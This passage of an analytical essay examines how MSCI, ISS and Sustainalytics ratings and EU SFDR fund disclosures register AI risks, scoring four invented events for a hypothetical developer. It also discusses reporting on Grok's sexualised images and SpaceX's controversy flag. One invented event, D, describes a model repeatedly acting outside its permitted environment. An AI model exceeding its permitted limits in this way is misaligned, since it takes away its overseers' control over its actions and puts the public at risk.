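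MSCI could reply that it lacks the data. Data breaches have a long history, and researchers publish their average cost every year, but nobody has comparable figures for AI models that exceed their permissions. MSCI recalibrates its ratings model annually and asks clients about proposed changes to industry Key Issues, so it could add AI risk once better evidence exists. But developers hold much of that evidence, and they would have more reason to publish it if raters gave them credit for doing so. An indicator for whether a developer publishes its test results would not require data on past incidents.

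An investor who reads the letter as a safety grade could make a serious mistake. A developer rated AA has done well compared with its industry, which may include many software companies that don't build AI models. If every developer became equally careless about loss of control, their letters could stay the same. Good scores on data security, staff development or governance can also compensate for a poor one elsewhere.

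Under MSCI's rules, a company directly involved in an ongoing "Very Severe" controversy cannot be rated AAA. MSCI's definition of AA has no such condition, and AA still counts as a "Leader" rating.

The parts of the rating are more informative than the letter grade. With version 5.0, MSCI added the scores and weights of individual indicators to its clients' data feeds. An analyst assessing an AI developer should first check whether Product Safety & Quality is among its Key Issues. If it is, the analyst should ask MSCI whether the testing indicator includes tests of AI models, and what evidence the company's score is based on.

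## Reading ISS scores for AI risk

MSCI has no Key Issue for AI, but in late 2025 ISS added AI by name to its Governance QualityScore, which covers only how a company is run. ISS also sells a Corporate Rating, a full ESG rating with social and environmental indicators, so an analyst who hears that a company "scores well with ISS" should first ask which product is meant.

### The three AI questions

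ISS STOXX's *Governance QualityScore*, a public summary of the method dated March 2026, divides governance into board structure, pay, shareholder rights, and audit and risk oversight. ISS has more than 300 factors and applies up to 209 of them to each company, depending on its region. It then ranks the company against others in that region and gives it a score from 1 to 10. The best score is 1, for the tenth of companies with the lowest governance risk.

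Ervine (2025), in *New AI & Vesting Factors in ISS Governance QualityScore*, lists the three AI questions that ISS added for the US:

- Q468: whether the board has oversight over AI
- Q469: how many directors have AI skills
- Q470: whether the company has policies and procedures for developing, deploying and monitoring AI.

The questions aren't limited to privacy or bias. A board overseeing AI could focus on data leaks or on models that exceed their limits, and either would fit Q468. This makes the questions broader than any of MSCI's privacy indicators, but it also means an investor can't tell from the answers which AI risks the board has considered.

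### What earns a yes, and whether it counts

ISS takes its answers from proxy statements, which companies send to shareholders before annual meetings, and from annual reports and other public documents. It uses no estimates. A company can ask ISS to correct its data, and companies could check their answers from 10 to 21 November 2025, before the new scores came out (ISS Sustainability Solutions, 2025). Because ISS relies on disclosed information, a company with a strict but unpublished AI policy will probably get a no on Q470.

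Neither the questions nor the public summary sets a minimum standard. ISS could plausibly answer yes to Q468 both for a board that discusses AI every month and for one whose audit committee has "emerging technologies, including AI" in its charter and discussed it once. The summary also doesn't define an AI skill, so a director who once ran a safety laboratory and one who sold AI software to retailers might both count towards Q469.

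The summary gives no weights and doesn't mention AI. The 2025 announcement referred clients to a separate document to find out "when they will be scored", which suggests ISS may collect some new answers before they affect scores. Even a scored factor may count only past a threshold. For example, ISS records every director who has served nine years or more, but these directors affect the score only if they make up over a third of the board (Goltser and Descovich, 2026, *ISS Annual Policy Survey Signals 2027 Changes*).

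Even if the AI questions count toward the score, their effect may be small. If every factor had the same weight, three questions out of 209 would make up about 1.4% of the score. ISS revises the method every year, so a question with no weight at launch could gain one later. An investor therefore needs the current weights before concluding that a good score reflects AI oversight.

Most boards would worry more about a vote against a director than about a lower score. According to Cooley's *Updates to ISS Governance QualityScore and Special Data Verification Period Open* (2018), the QualityScore had no effect on ISS's voting recommendations at that time, although some of its factors overlapped with ISS's voting policies. AI doesn't appear to be a priority for the 2027 policies. ISS surveyed investors and companies about those policies in summer 2026. Goltser and Descovich selected the questions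 they considered relevant to the US, which cover topics such as directors' tenure, pay and climate disclosure.

### How many companies answer yes

ISS's *Mind the Governance Gap* (2026) counts the answers for 3,048 US companies in the Russell 3000 and S&P 500 indices, using data from January 2026. Of these companies, 245 (8%) disclosed board oversight of AI, 275 (9%) disclosed an AI policy, and 481 (16%) disclosed at least one director with AI skills.

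Industrials, information technology, consumer discretionary, financials and health care accounted for nearly 75% of the companies with board oversight of AI and 83% of those with an AI-skilled director. Only 128 companies in these sectors had two or more such directors. ISS warns that many boards depend on a "lone expert", whose departure would leave nobody able to question what managers say about AI.

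The gap between 16% and 9% means that at least 206 companies had a director with AI skills but no published AI policy. An MSCI Institute study of 1,120 companies found a similar gap. The share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% to 25%, but only 14% met all five of the study's tests of integration.

ISS goes further than its evidence when it describes most US companies as using AI in a "policy vacuum". It counted disclosures, and a company can have a policy that it hasn't published. Many of the documents ISS reviewed were probably written before it announced the questions, so companies had no particular reason to include the answers. The January figures are best treated as a baseline. If the share of companies with board oversight doubles by 2028, some of the increase will come from companies disclosing what they already do.

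Other counts of board oversight are much higher. ISS-Corporate (2024), the part of the ISS group that sells services to companies, found it at roughly 15% of S&P 500 companies, and ISS-Corporate (2025) found it at 31.6%. A survey by UNESCO and the Thomson Reuters Foundation gives 40%.

| Count | Companies | What counts as oversight | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISS, January 2026 | 3,048 US companies, large and small | Board-level oversight of AI | 8% |
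| ISS-Corporate, filings from September 2022 to September 2023 | S&P 500 | Board or committee responsibility, a director with AI expertise, or an AI ethics board or similar body | About 15% |
| ISS-Corporate, 2024 | S&P 500 | A similarly broad definition | 31.6% |

The definition explains part of the difference. ISS-Corporate counts a director with AI expertise as a form of oversight, whereas the QualityScore has a separate question for it. If ISS combined the two answers in its January data, its 8% would rise to between 16% and 24%, depending on how many companies count under both questions. Company size probably explains much of the rest, since the S&P 500 contains only large firms and the Russell 3000 includes many small ones with less to say about AI. Differences in definition and in the companies covered are also the most likely reasons for the 40% in the UNESCO survey. The claims that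 40% of boards oversee AI and that 8% do could therefore both be correct.

### The example company's answers

ISS would record yes for Q468 if the example company's audit committee had AI in its charter, two for Q469 if two of the company's directors had worked at AI companies, and yes for Q470 if its website carried an AI policy.

None of the four events changes those answers. The committee still has its charter after the leak in event A, and the policy is still on the website after the discriminatory hiring in event B. The answers are the same whether the attack in event C has 200 victims or 200,000. After the model acts outside its permitted environment in event D, the company still has its two directors with AI skills. Event A might affect other governance factors, but not the AI answers. Those answers would also stay the same if the company dismissed its safety testers and left the policy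 online.

The answers can even improve after a disaster. A developer with no AI oversight might respond to event C by making a board committee responsible for AI and publishing a policy. ISS would then change two answers from no to yes. An investor who looked only at these questions would conclude, perhaps correctly, that the company had become better governed, but wouldn't learn that the changes followed serious harm to 200 people.

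### Whether formal oversight deserves credit

Critics can fairly say that such questions reward form over substance. A company can get a yes by adding a sentence to a charter, and it has an incentive to do so once it knows that ISS checks for it. Many investors share this doubt. In ISS's *Benchmark Policy Survey* (2025), 69% of investors said that public disclosure alone does not necessarily mean that a board understands AI well, and another 12% saw little correlation between disclosure and understanding. Only 19% considered disclosure a strong sign of understanding.

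The reply is that someone with authority has to be responsible for a risk before the company can handle it. In event D, engineers may want to delay a release that the chief executive has promised to customers. If no director has the job of asking about test results, the engineers have nobody above the chief executive to tell. A written policy also helps, because staff can point to it when managers ignore it. This reasoning applies to every kind of AI risk, including ones nobody foresaw when the company wrote its policy.

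I would not call either side wrong, because they are describing different answers.

If a company that builds general-purpose models answered no, that would be alarming, because its directors would be admitting that they don't oversee its main source of risk. But most leading developers can probably answer yes, which shows only that they have taken the first step. The questions are therefore least useful for distinguishing between the companies whose AI could do the most harm.

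Investors want formal evidence of board oversight. Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *US AI Oversight Through Three Lenses* (2026) reports that 65% of US investors think all companies should clearly disclose how their boards oversee AI, and that 49% want the duty written into a committee charter or similar document. ISS also asked what would show that a board is equipped to oversee AI, allowing multiple answers. About 88% of investors chose directors' AI expertise, which Q469 counts, and about 84% chose evidence that the company has built AI into its risk management, which a yes on Q470 doesn't establish.

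A global framework could give Q470 more substance, because ISS could then check each company's policy against the same list. Investors and companies disagree about whether companies should be expected to use one yet. ISS asked whether a company that makes significant use of AI should assess its risks with a framework such as the OECD AI Principles or the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards agency. Of the 158 investors who answered, 58% thought this was probably timely for most companies. Of the 57 other respondents, 16% agreed and 84% called it premature. Companies would have to do the work, which may explain some of their reluctance. But a small retailer with one chatbot has a better case for waiting than a model developer.

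The survey's options were more demanding for companies like the example developer. Respondents were split among the three views it offered on AI expertise: that most boards need some, that only companies with AI at their core or with significant AI risks need an expert or a dedicated committee, and that outside advisers are enough for all other companies. Under any of these views, an AI developer would need more than outside advisers.

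ISS suggests that investors use the data to start conversations with companies about how deep their oversight goes. For event D, an investor could ask how soon the test results reached the board, whether the directors can stop a release, and whether they have ever done so. ISS mentions algorithmic bias and data privacy as the risks investors might assess through an AI policy, so an investor who cares about misuse or loss of control will have to raise those two risks.

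### AI in the Corporate Rating

The Corporate Rating has a wider purpose than the QualityScore or MSCI's rating. According to ISS STOXX's *Corporate Rating*, it applies double materiality, so ISS, unlike MSCI, can't defend a gap on AI by saying that danger to the public is outside the rating's purpose.

ISS draws on about 700 indicators and applies roughly 100 to each company, with weights that depend on the industry. It grades each indicator on a twelve-step scale from A+ (4.00) to D- (1.00) and combines the results into an overall grade on the same scale. Companies get "Prime" status if they reach the grade set for their industry, which is between C and B-. The required grade is higher in industries with greater risks and harms, so an oil company needs a better grade than an education company.

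The public summary names no AI indicator, but it doesn't list the indicators for software, internet or any other industry, so ISS may assess AI in those industries without saying so publicly. A client can ask ISS for the full list of indicators it applies to the developer's industry.

ISS gives a D- on an indicator if it can't find relevant information and can't make an assumption from predefined standards. A developer that said nothing about its safety tests would therefore get the lowest grade on an indicator for them. This would be useful because under MSCI's rating, a developer has little to gain from publishing its results and can lose if they are bad. The effect on the overall score would still be small. With 100 equally weighted indicators, improving one from D- to A+ would add 0.03, about a ninth of the distance between two grades.

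There is little sign that investors were asking for such an indicator when ISS last published their views. ISS STOXX's *Annual Corporate Rating Survey* (2025) lists the topics investors considered most relevant for technology, media and telecommunications. Cyber risk and customer privacy came first at 91%, followed by climate change, resource efficiency, government relations and union rights. The results are a weak guide to what investors want now, because only 31 took part, nearly all based in Europe, and they answered in late 2024.

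AI harms can also affect the Corporate Rating through controversies. ISS updates a rating between annual reviews when a significant controversy arises, and it uses its separate Norm-Based Research on breaches of global norms as a stress test. According to the survey, controversy indicators have weights of 20% for moderate cases, 50% for severe ones and 80% for very severe ones. If ISS judged event C very severe with 200 victims, it would get the highest weight, and that weight would be the same with 200,000 victims. Event D has no weight until someone outside the company learns of it and ISS decides it is a controversy.

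## Scoring AI incidents and warnings as controversies

ESG ratings rely heavily on what a company publishes about itself. Controversy cases start with reports from outside the company, so they give analysts a better chance of finding AI incidents that the company would prefer not to disclose.

The April 2026 edition of MSCI's *Controversies and Global Norms Methodology* sets out the rules for these cases (MSCI, 2026). Neither the rules nor the appendices mention AI, but they contain enough thresholds to score the example company's four events. They follow impact materiality, except in some governance cases that MSCI judges by their financial consequences. MSCI therefore can't ignore an AI harm here just because it cost the developer little, although it can in its letter rating.

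### From allegation to flag

A controversy case requires an allegation, which can be any claim, accusation or criticism in a published source that MSCI or its contractor has vetted. The allegation doesn't have to involve a lawsuit, and MSCI doesn't check whether it is true.

MSCI assigns each case to one of 28 themes. It sorts social cases by whether they harm customers, workers or everyone else. A single news report can lead to several cases, so a report about a dangerous model might lead to one case about product safety and another about the board.

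MSCI then makes two judgements about severity. The first, "nature of harm", depends on how hard the harm is to reverse. MSCI rates death and permanent disability as very serious, debilitating injury as serious, and minor, treatable injury as medium. It rates harm as minimal if it is only potential, or if the impact is "projected in the future or not yet defined", as with a protest against an oil pipeline that has not been built yet.

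"Scale of impact" usually depends on the number of people affected. The top band starts at 1,000 people, or at harm in more than eight countries. The two judgements together give the severity:

| Scale of impact | Very serious harm | Serious harm | Medium harm | Minimal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely widespread (1,000 people or more) | Very severe | Severe | Severe | Moderate |
| Extensive (25 to 999) | Very severe | Severe | Moderate | Moderate |
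| Limited (10 to 24) | Severe | Moderate | Minor | Minor |
| Low (fewer than 10) | Moderate | Moderate | Minor | Minor |

MSCI can raise the result by one level, for example if the company covered up the event or punished workers who voiced concerns. It also does this for harm to certain vulnerable groups, such as indigenous peoples and civilians in some conflicts. Children don't count as a vulnerable group because of their age alone, which matters for chatbots that many teenagers use. MSCI lowers the result by one level for events and practices that ended at least 20 years ago.

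The company's role is usually direct if its operations, products or services allegedly caused or contributed to the harm. It is usually indirect if third parties misused the product, if the link runs through a business relationship, or if an unfinished investigation leaves the role uncertain. The last input is the status of the case. Lower scores are worse:

| Severity | Ongoing, direct role | Ongoing, indirect role | Partially concluded, direct role | Partially concluded, indirect role | Concluded, direct role | Concluded, indirect role |
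|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very severe | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Severe | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Moderate | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 7 |
| Minor | 6 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

A company that scores 0 gets a red flag, 1 an orange flag, 2 to 4 a yellow flag, and above 4 a green flag. A company with no cases scores 10.

### The example company's scores

The events below are invented, and their scores come from applying MSCI's public rules, not from MSCI itself. In each case, critics have made the event public and are still complaining, so the case is ongoing.

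| Event | Nature of harm | Scale | Severity | Role | Score and flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: leaked conversations | Medium | Extremely widespread | Severe | Direct | 1, orange |
| B: discriminatory hiring, 1,000 or more applicants reported | Medium | Extremely widespread | Severe | Direct | 1, orange |
| B: same, but nobody reports a number | Medium | Limited | Minor | Direct | 6, green |
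| C: attack using the model | Serious | Extensive | Severe | Indirect | 2, yellow |
| D: model acting outside its limits | Minimal | Extremely widespread | Moderate | Direct | 4, yellow |

For privacy cases, MSCI sets the threshold for its top band of scale at 1 million people instead of 1,000, and event A passes that threshold too. An ordinary breach with no proven misuse of the data counts as minimal harm, which would make A moderate, with a score of 4. But unauthorised access to medical or financial data counts as medium harm, as does a regulatory investigation. Two million people's chatbot conversations would almost certainly include details of illness and debt, so an orange flag is more likely. If criminals used the conversations for extortion, the flag would be red.

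The discrimination theme covers a company's own workers, so Event B doesn't fit it if the rejected applicants had applied to the developer's customers. The closest theme is "Other" in the labour group. MSCI appears to treat denial of opportunity as medium harm. The developer's role is direct because its customers used the product as intended, much like the role of the pacemaker manufacturer in one of MSCI's examples.

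The score for B then depends on whether anyone has counted the applicants. When an allegation suggests far-reaching harm but gives no figures, MSCI uses the "limited" band. This moves the case from orange to green, even though the harm to the applicants is the same. Victims of biased hiring software are especially likely to go uncounted because they seldom know about the bias.

Event C scores better than the data leak only because the attackers were outsiders. If the developer's role were judged direct, Event C would also score 1. MSCI's wording could support that judgment, because a product can "contribute" to a harm even when somebody else misuses it. A developer that had ignored reports of similar attacks would find it hard to argue that its role was indirect. Still, MSCI lists misuse by third parties as an indirect case, so an indirect role is more likely.

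Event D gets a yellow flag only if the researchers' warning is specific enough. If they name a figure above 1,000 or describe harm in more than eight countries, D counts as extremely widespread. If they say only that many people could die, D counts as limited, and the case becomes minor with a score of 6. Even an extremely widespread event would get a green flag, with a score of 5, if MSCI considered the developer's role indirect, perhaps because an investigation was unresolved.

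MSCI's general rule on projected harm describes D more closely than its rule on the health effects of products, which would support a harsher score. The health rule counts "significant health risks" as serious harm and doesn't say that anyone must already be ill. An analyst who applied it to the model would rate D severe and give it an orange flag, but the rule seems better suited to a drug with known side effects.

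The flag could also change if the researchers were employees and the developer fired them for speaking up. D would then rise from moderate to severe, and its score would fall from 4 to 1. A higher number of predicted deaths could not lower the score that far.

Investors can also influence the result through the governance theme, where MSCI can measure scale by the number of critics. MSCI treats public criticism from ten institutional investors as extremely widespread, and it appears to treat most criticism of a board as medium harm. If ten large funds publicly criticized the board's handling of event D, the governance case could therefore be severe and orange while the product safety case stayed yellow.

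The example company's overall score is 1 regardless of D, because MSCI uses the worst case. MSCI's company reports summarize severe and very severe cases, so an analyst may have to look through the individual themes to find D.

### How the score responds to more victims

The next table keeps every case ongoing and changes only the number of people harmed.

| People affected | Serious injuries, indirect role | Deaths, indirect role | Deaths, direct role | Predicted deaths, direct role |
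|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 10 | 5, green | 5, green | 4, yellow | 6, green |
| 10 to 24 | 5, green | 2, yellow | 1, orange | 6, green |
| 25 to 999 | 2, yellow | 1, orange | 0, red | 4, yellow |
| 1,000 or more | 2, yellow | 1, orange | 0, red | 4, yellow |

Event C scores 2 whether it has 25 victims, 200 or 200,000. If the attack killed people, the score would be 1, and it would not change further above 25 deaths. An attack that killed a million people would bring only an orange flag if MSCI regarded the developer's role as indirect.

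The last column matters most for catastrophic risk. A warning that the developer's own model could kill a million people scores 4, the same as an accident in which its product killed one person. These bands are too coarse for a product with hundreds of millions of users, though they work reasonably well for factory accidents, where 1,000 victims is a very large number.

### When critics fall silent

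A company can close a case by fixing the problem, settling with the people affected or getting the allegation dismissed. MSCI may also conclude a moderate case one year after the latest public criticism, a severe case after two years and a very severe one after three, whatever the company has done. A year after concluding a case, MSCI removes it from the company's profile. MSCI shortened these timelines in October 2025.

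If the researchers in event D publish their warning, get no response and move on to other work, the score rises from 4 to 6 after a year of silence and the flag turns green. After two years MSCI drops the case, even if the model still leaves its permitted environment every week. A developer that fixed the fault but still has vocal critics would score 5, one point worse than the developer that did nothing, because MSCI treats its case as only partially concluded while criticism persists.

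This is a sensible way to deal with old disputes that nobody cares about any more. But silence is poor evidence that a company has repaired an internal technical fault, since outsiders can't see whether the fault remains.

### Which cases reach the norms screens

MSCI uses the flags to screen companies against global norms. A red flag on a relevant topic means "fail", an orange flag means "watch list", and a yellow or green flag means "pass". MSCI warns that a pass doesn't show that a company follows the norm, or even that there are no relevant allegations.

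The topics differ from screen to screen:

| Event | OECD Guidelines | UN Guiding Principles | UN Global Compact |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: orange flag | Watch list | Pass | Pass |
| B: orange flag, under "Other" labour cases | Watch list | Watch list | Pass |
| C: yellow flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| D: yellow flag | Pass | Pass | Pass |

Event A passes the UN Guiding Principles screen because MSCI excludes customer privacy cases from it. MSCI also excludes product safety cases, so if the developer's own model caused mass deaths and MSCI recorded the case only under product safety, the company would get a red flag and fail the OECD screen but pass the Guiding Principles one. A second case under human rights could make the company fail that screen too, but an investor shouldn't assume that MSCI would open one.

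MSCI says it doesn't extend the norms beyond what the documents state. This is hard to reconcile with the Principles, which cover all internationally recognised human rights, including privacy and life. The screen also treats privacy inconsistently, because it includes the surveillance of employees. MSCI expanded the topics in this screen and the Global Compact screen in April 2026, but customer privacy still isn't among them.

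The screens also don't assess due diligence unless someone alleges harm. A developer with no human rights policy passes the Guiding Principles screen if nobody has accused it of anything. The screen's name could easily mislead an investor, since the Principles are largely about what a company should do before harm occurs. EU funds use such screens, so this omission can affect what they hold.

### SpaceX's orange flag

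SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, is the closest public example of a listed AI company with a controversy flag. On 11 June 2026, the day before SpaceX first sold shares to the public, MSCI gave it a CCC rating, a controversy score of 1 and an orange flag, according to Eco-Business' *SpaceX's rock bottom ESG rating reignites debate over sustainability scores*. Asia Business Daily's *SpaceX Receives Lowest 'CCC' ESG Rating from MSCI Ahead of IPO* credits the news to the Financial Times.

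It was already public that xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. In April, Satter, Wang and Dastin reported for Reuters that SpaceX had warned in its prospectus that it could lose access to some markets because of related investigations. According to *SpaceX Faces Legal and Reputational Fallout Over Grok AI's Explicit Content* (2026), an OECD incident monitor entry that doesn't represent the organisation's official views, the company had reserved more than $500 million for possible litigation losses.

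The reported scale is far above MSCI's top band. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Fintech Plans Disrupted Outside Morgan Stanley HQ* cites a letter from Democratic members of a US House committee with estimates that Grok generated 23,000 sexualised images of children in 11 days, along with at least 1.8 million posts of sexualised images of women. MSCI counts people rather than images or posts, but the number of people could hardly be below 1,000.

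MSCI lists the sexual abuse of minors as very serious harm. If it treated generated images the same way, the case would be very severe. The score would then be 1 if MSCI blamed users for misusing Grok, or 0 if it held the company directly responsible for a product with deliberately loose filters. SpaceX's actual score is 1, which is consistent with MSCI blaming users.

A score of 1 would also fit many other cases, since any severe, direct and ongoing case receives it. One possible case is the lawsuit that the NAACP, a US civil rights organisation, filed against xAI in April over air pollution from the gas turbines that power its data centres, which Kolodny (2026) reported for CNBC. That lawsuit does not concern an AI model's output. None of the press accounts, including *SpaceX stock sinks after receiving the lowest possible ESG rating* (Tolomia, 2026), names the case behind the flag. An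 investor would need MSCI's full report to know whether Grok contributed to the flag.

xAI also provides a possible example of MSCI's rule on punishing workers. A former employee claims in court that xAI and SpaceX dismissed him after he repeatedly raised safety concerns, according to crypto.news' *Elon Musk battles Grok safety claims before SpaceX debut*. This is an unproven allegation, but MSCI records allegations. It could open a separate labour case or raise the severity of a related safety case by one level.

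### How ISS treats potential harm

ISS sells a competing product, Norm-Based Research, which covers more than 26,000 issuers. Its scores rise with severity, unlike MSCI's, from 1 for no allegation to 10 for the worst cases. ISS STOXX's *Norm-Based Research Methodology & Research Process* (2026) defines severity as a measure of "actual or potential adverse impact", so the definition includes future harm.

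ISS also gives more weight to verification than MSCI, which can give a red flag based on press reports alone. Under ISS, a company gets a red signal, with a score of 10, only if an authoritative body has verified a very severe failure that the company hasn't addressed. Credible but unverified allegations of severe harm score 8, which is amber.

ISS may be stricter on event C. It generally considers a company to have contributed to a harm if the company supplied a product, even a general one, to the party responsible. If the attackers were paying customers, the developer could be a contributor, and a severe case would score 8 before verification and 9 after. With enough deaths and no adequate response, the score could reach 10. The argument that the developer contributed is weaker if the attackers stole the model, since they would have no business relationship with the developer.

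ISS would probably rate the severity of Event D as "potential", which it uses when the impact or the company's involvement is unclear. In its examples on union rights, ISS also classes harm that hasn't happened yet as potential. A "potential" rating suggests a score of 5, a green signal labelled "under observation".

ISS treats military equipment differently. It can rate a case as severe before anyone has been hurt if a company has supplied equipment and ISS expects the buyer to violate human rights law with critical consequences. A rater can therefore give a forecast a high severity when it has a firm enough basis, which for weapons includes the buyer's conduct and a long-established body of law.

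There is less law of that kind for AI. *Norm-Based Research*, ISS STOXX's shorter summary of the method, says the company considers how mature a standard and its specific expectations of businesses are. The standards that cover data leaks are easily mature enough. For loss of control, an analyst could cite the OECD's 2026 guidance, under which developers should stop when significant harm is imminent and they can't manage the risk. ISS might reply that one recent document doesn't yet establish a mature expectation.

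Two other details could help get event D recorded. ISS has a theme for failures of human rights due diligence that have "the potential to result in" abuses, which would fit a developer that ignored its own test results. ISS also accepts a company's own statements as verification of its conduct, so published test results could establish what happened. ISS would still need a standard under which the conduct counts as a failure.

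Until June 2025, ISS also had a category for an "imminent failure to respect established norms", which scored 9. ISS STOXX now gives that score to verified, severe failures. The old category might have suited event D, although ISS never said whether it would cover a dangerous test result.

### Sustainalytics' two assessments

Sustainalytics, part of the financial research company Morningstar, rates controversies from category 1 to category 5, the worst. According to its *Controversy Ratings Research* (2025), Sustainalytics assesses each event twice, once for its impact on people and the environment and once for the financial risk to the company. The worse result becomes the event's category.

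This helps with harms that pose little financial risk to the company, because a low financial risk can't cancel a high impact. It could also help with event D, where nobody has suffered but a delayed release might cost the developer billions. But D may not qualify for assessment, because Sustainalytics starts from an incident, meaning a company activity that "yields adverse effects", and D has had none.

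None of Sustainalytics' 41 event types is specific to AI. Events A to C could fall under data privacy, human rights or the social impact of products, and D perhaps under product quality and safety. It doesn't publish thresholds like MSCI's, so an outsider can't work out the events' categories.

Its rules on sources would make it difficult for D to reach a high category. Categories 4 and 5 require two reputable sources from the past three years. At least one must be a major news outlet, a leading international campaign group, a court, a regulatory filing or the company's own reporting. A warning from a university laboratory wouldn't be enough until a newspaper covered it or the developer confirmed it.

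### Whether a record of allegations can include warnings

Raters can defend this approach by saying that they record allegations and do not forecast. A court case or a data leak gives them something definite to describe, but MSCI's analysts have no special ability to judge whether an AI model might kill a million people. If they tried, they would have to choose between experts who disagree, and a company could lose investors because of a wrong prediction.

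Raters already face complaints that they treat allegations too much like facts. *Coalition Applauds MSCI's Actions to Safeguard Against Bias in ESG ratings* reports that MSCI responded by adding a notice to its controversy reports saying that the cases are allegations it hasn't investigated, and by letting companies add their rebuttals. Scoring speculative disasters would make such complaints more frequent and harder to answer.

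The defence is a convincing reason not to estimate probabilities, but it doesn't justify giving every predicted harm the same minimal rating, because MSCI already opens cases about predictions. When people protest against a planned pipeline, MSCI records their fears without deciding whether it will leak. It could also record that credible researchers fear mass deaths, and show the severity of the predicted harm separately from the harm so far. The reader would then see "no harm yet, very serious harm alleged to be possible", which is more accurate than "minimal" and requires no forecast from MSCI.

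A separate field would need some protection against frivolous warnings. Raters could require evidence from the product, such as the test results in event D, and a source with relevant expertise. ISS already considers whether a claimant has first-hand knowledge or recognised expertise.

There is also some evidence that controversy records matter to investors who care only about money. MSCI's *The Return and Risk Characteristics of Controversy-Driven Exclusions* (2025) found that companies that lost their green flag generally had slower earnings growth, except when the controversy was environmental. The study covered controversies of every kind, so it doesn't show that warnings about AI predict losses. Raters would have to record these warnings and their severity for some years before anyone could test whether they do.

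## Tracing AI risk into EU fund disclosures

Asset managers who buy norms screens and ratings use them partly to fill in legal disclosures. In the EU, the Sustainable Finance Disclosure Regulation (SFDR) has required these disclosures since March 2021. According to the European Commission, funds with sustainability features, which report under the regulation's Articles 8 and 9, hold almost half of the assets under management in the EU.

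### What the regulation asks of a fund

Every fund has to describe how its manager takes account of sustainability risk, meaning an environmental, social or governance event or condition that could materially reduce the value of an investment. The definition includes events that haven't happened yet, so a manager could mention event D here, for example because a regulator might ban the model. But the disclosure is about the whole fund, so a few general paragraphs in the prospectus that name no company can be enough.

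The SFDR also covers harm to others, under the heading of principal adverse impacts. The rules define these as "the most significant negative impacts of investment decisions on sustainability factors", according to the insurer Allianz. Those factors include social matters and respect for human rights, so the definition is wide enough to cover all four of the example company's events. Managers with more than 500 employees must report a fixed set of indicators covering all their investments, while smaller managers may instead explain why they don't.

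An Article 8 fund promotes environmental or social characteristics and may invest only in companies with good governance, in particular sound management structures, employee relations, staff pay and tax compliance. An Article 9 fund has sustainable investment as its objective. A holding counts as a sustainable investment if it contributes to an environmental or social objective, does not significantly harm any other such objective, and meets the same good governance test.

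A manager could use these tests to assess AI risk. A developer whose board doesn't oversee AI arguably lacks sound management structures, and the answers to ISS's three AI questions would provide some evidence. Dismissing safety researchers for speaking up would be relevant to employee relations. For "do no significant harm", the manager must take the adverse impact indicators into account and explain whether the investment is aligned with the OECD Guidelines and the UN Guiding Principles. A manager who applied the Principles in full would have to consider event D. However, the law sets no threshold for significant harm, and a manager who relies on a vendor's screen will mostly learn about harm that has already led to a public allegation.

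### The social indicators

The European Commission's *Annex to the Commission Delegated Regulation* (2022) contains the indicators. Fourteen are mandatory for investments in companies. Nine of those are environmental and the other five are social:

| Mandatory social indicator | What the manager reports | AI harm it could include |
|---|---|---|
| 10. Violations of the UN Global Compact principles or OECD Guidelines | Share of investments in companies involved in violations | Any kind, if the manager accepts that it is a violation |
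| 11. Lack of processes to monitor compliance with those norms | Share of investments in companies without such policies or complaints procedures | None directly, but it could identify a badly prepared developer |
| 12. Gender pay gap | Average gap | None |
| 13. Board gender diversity | Average ratio of women to men | None |
| 14. Controversial weapons | Share of investments in companies that make or sell mines, cluster munitions, or chemical or biological weapons | None, unless the developer itself makes or sells such weapons |

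Indicator 14 would not cover a developer whose model helps a terrorist make a biological weapon, because the developer has neither made nor sold the weapon.

Managers must also report at least one optional social indicator. Of the 17 that concern companies, three cover workplace accidents and three cover corruption. The other 11 cover supplier codes of conduct, employee complaints, whistleblower protection, discrimination, chief executives' pay, human rights policies, due diligence, human trafficking, child labour, forced labour and severe human rights incidents.

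No indicator, mandatory or optional, mentions AI, data or digital harm. The optional due diligence indicator is the most promising for event D because it applies before anyone is harmed. But a developer that checks its suppliers' labour conditions and ignores its own model could probably still show that it has a due diligence process. The indicator on severe human rights incidents could count event C, but only as one case, regardless of the number of victims. The discrimination indicator covers incidents within the companies a fund owns, so it fits event B only if the developer used the model to choose its own staff. A fund manager can also avoid reporting on any of these by choosing another optional indicator, such as days lost to workplace injuries.

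In 2023 the European Supervisory Authorities, the EU bodies that oversee banking, insurance and securities markets, proposed more social indicators. The new mandatory ones would have covered tobacco, low wages, interference with trade unions and earnings in uncooperative tax jurisdictions. One optional indicator covered companies without a complaints procedure for consumers and end-users, and could have applied to a chatbot developer. None of the proposed indicators mentioned AI or data, and the Commission didn't adopt the proposal.

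### The example company in a fund

AI harm therefore enters a fund's figures mainly through indicator 10. Managers rarely investigate violations themselves, but they can buy the data. ISS STOXX's *SFDR Principal Adverse Impact Solution*, for instance, supplies data for all the mandatory indicators. Suppose a manager uses MSCI's OECD screen instead and runs a €100 million fund with €5 million in the example company and no problems in any other holding.

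| What has happened | Screen result | Indicator 10 if only fails count | Indicator 10 if the watch list counts too |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events C and D only | Pass | 0% | 0% |
| All four events | Watch list, because of A and B | 0% | 5% |
| C kills 200 people and MSCI judges the developer's role direct | Fail | 5% | 5% |
| The same, with 200,000 deaths | Fail | 5% | 5% |

The indicator stays at zero after events C and D under either counting method, which means only that no holding reached the vendor's threshold for a violation.

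The last two rows have the same result despite a difference of 199,800 deaths, because indicator 10 measures the share of the fund invested in companies with violations, not how much harm those companies did. Triglav Skladi (2023), a Slovenian fund manager, reports it in the standard form, as a "share of investments". Selling half the shares would halve the figure to about 2.5% but would not help the victims.

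The figure is even smaller in the manager's report on all its funds. If the firm manages €2 billion and only this fund owns the developer, the 5% becomes 0.25%. Firm-level figures are averages of four quarter-end values, so if the developer first failed the screen in November, that year's figure would be about 0.06%.

A manager doesn't have to accept the vendor's answer. It could read the OECD's 2026 AI guidance, conclude that the developer should have stopped when its tests found the behaviour in event D, and count the holding as a violation. Another manager with the same shares could report zero. Both might be acting in good faith, but reporting zero takes less work and makes the report look better.

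### What the reform would change

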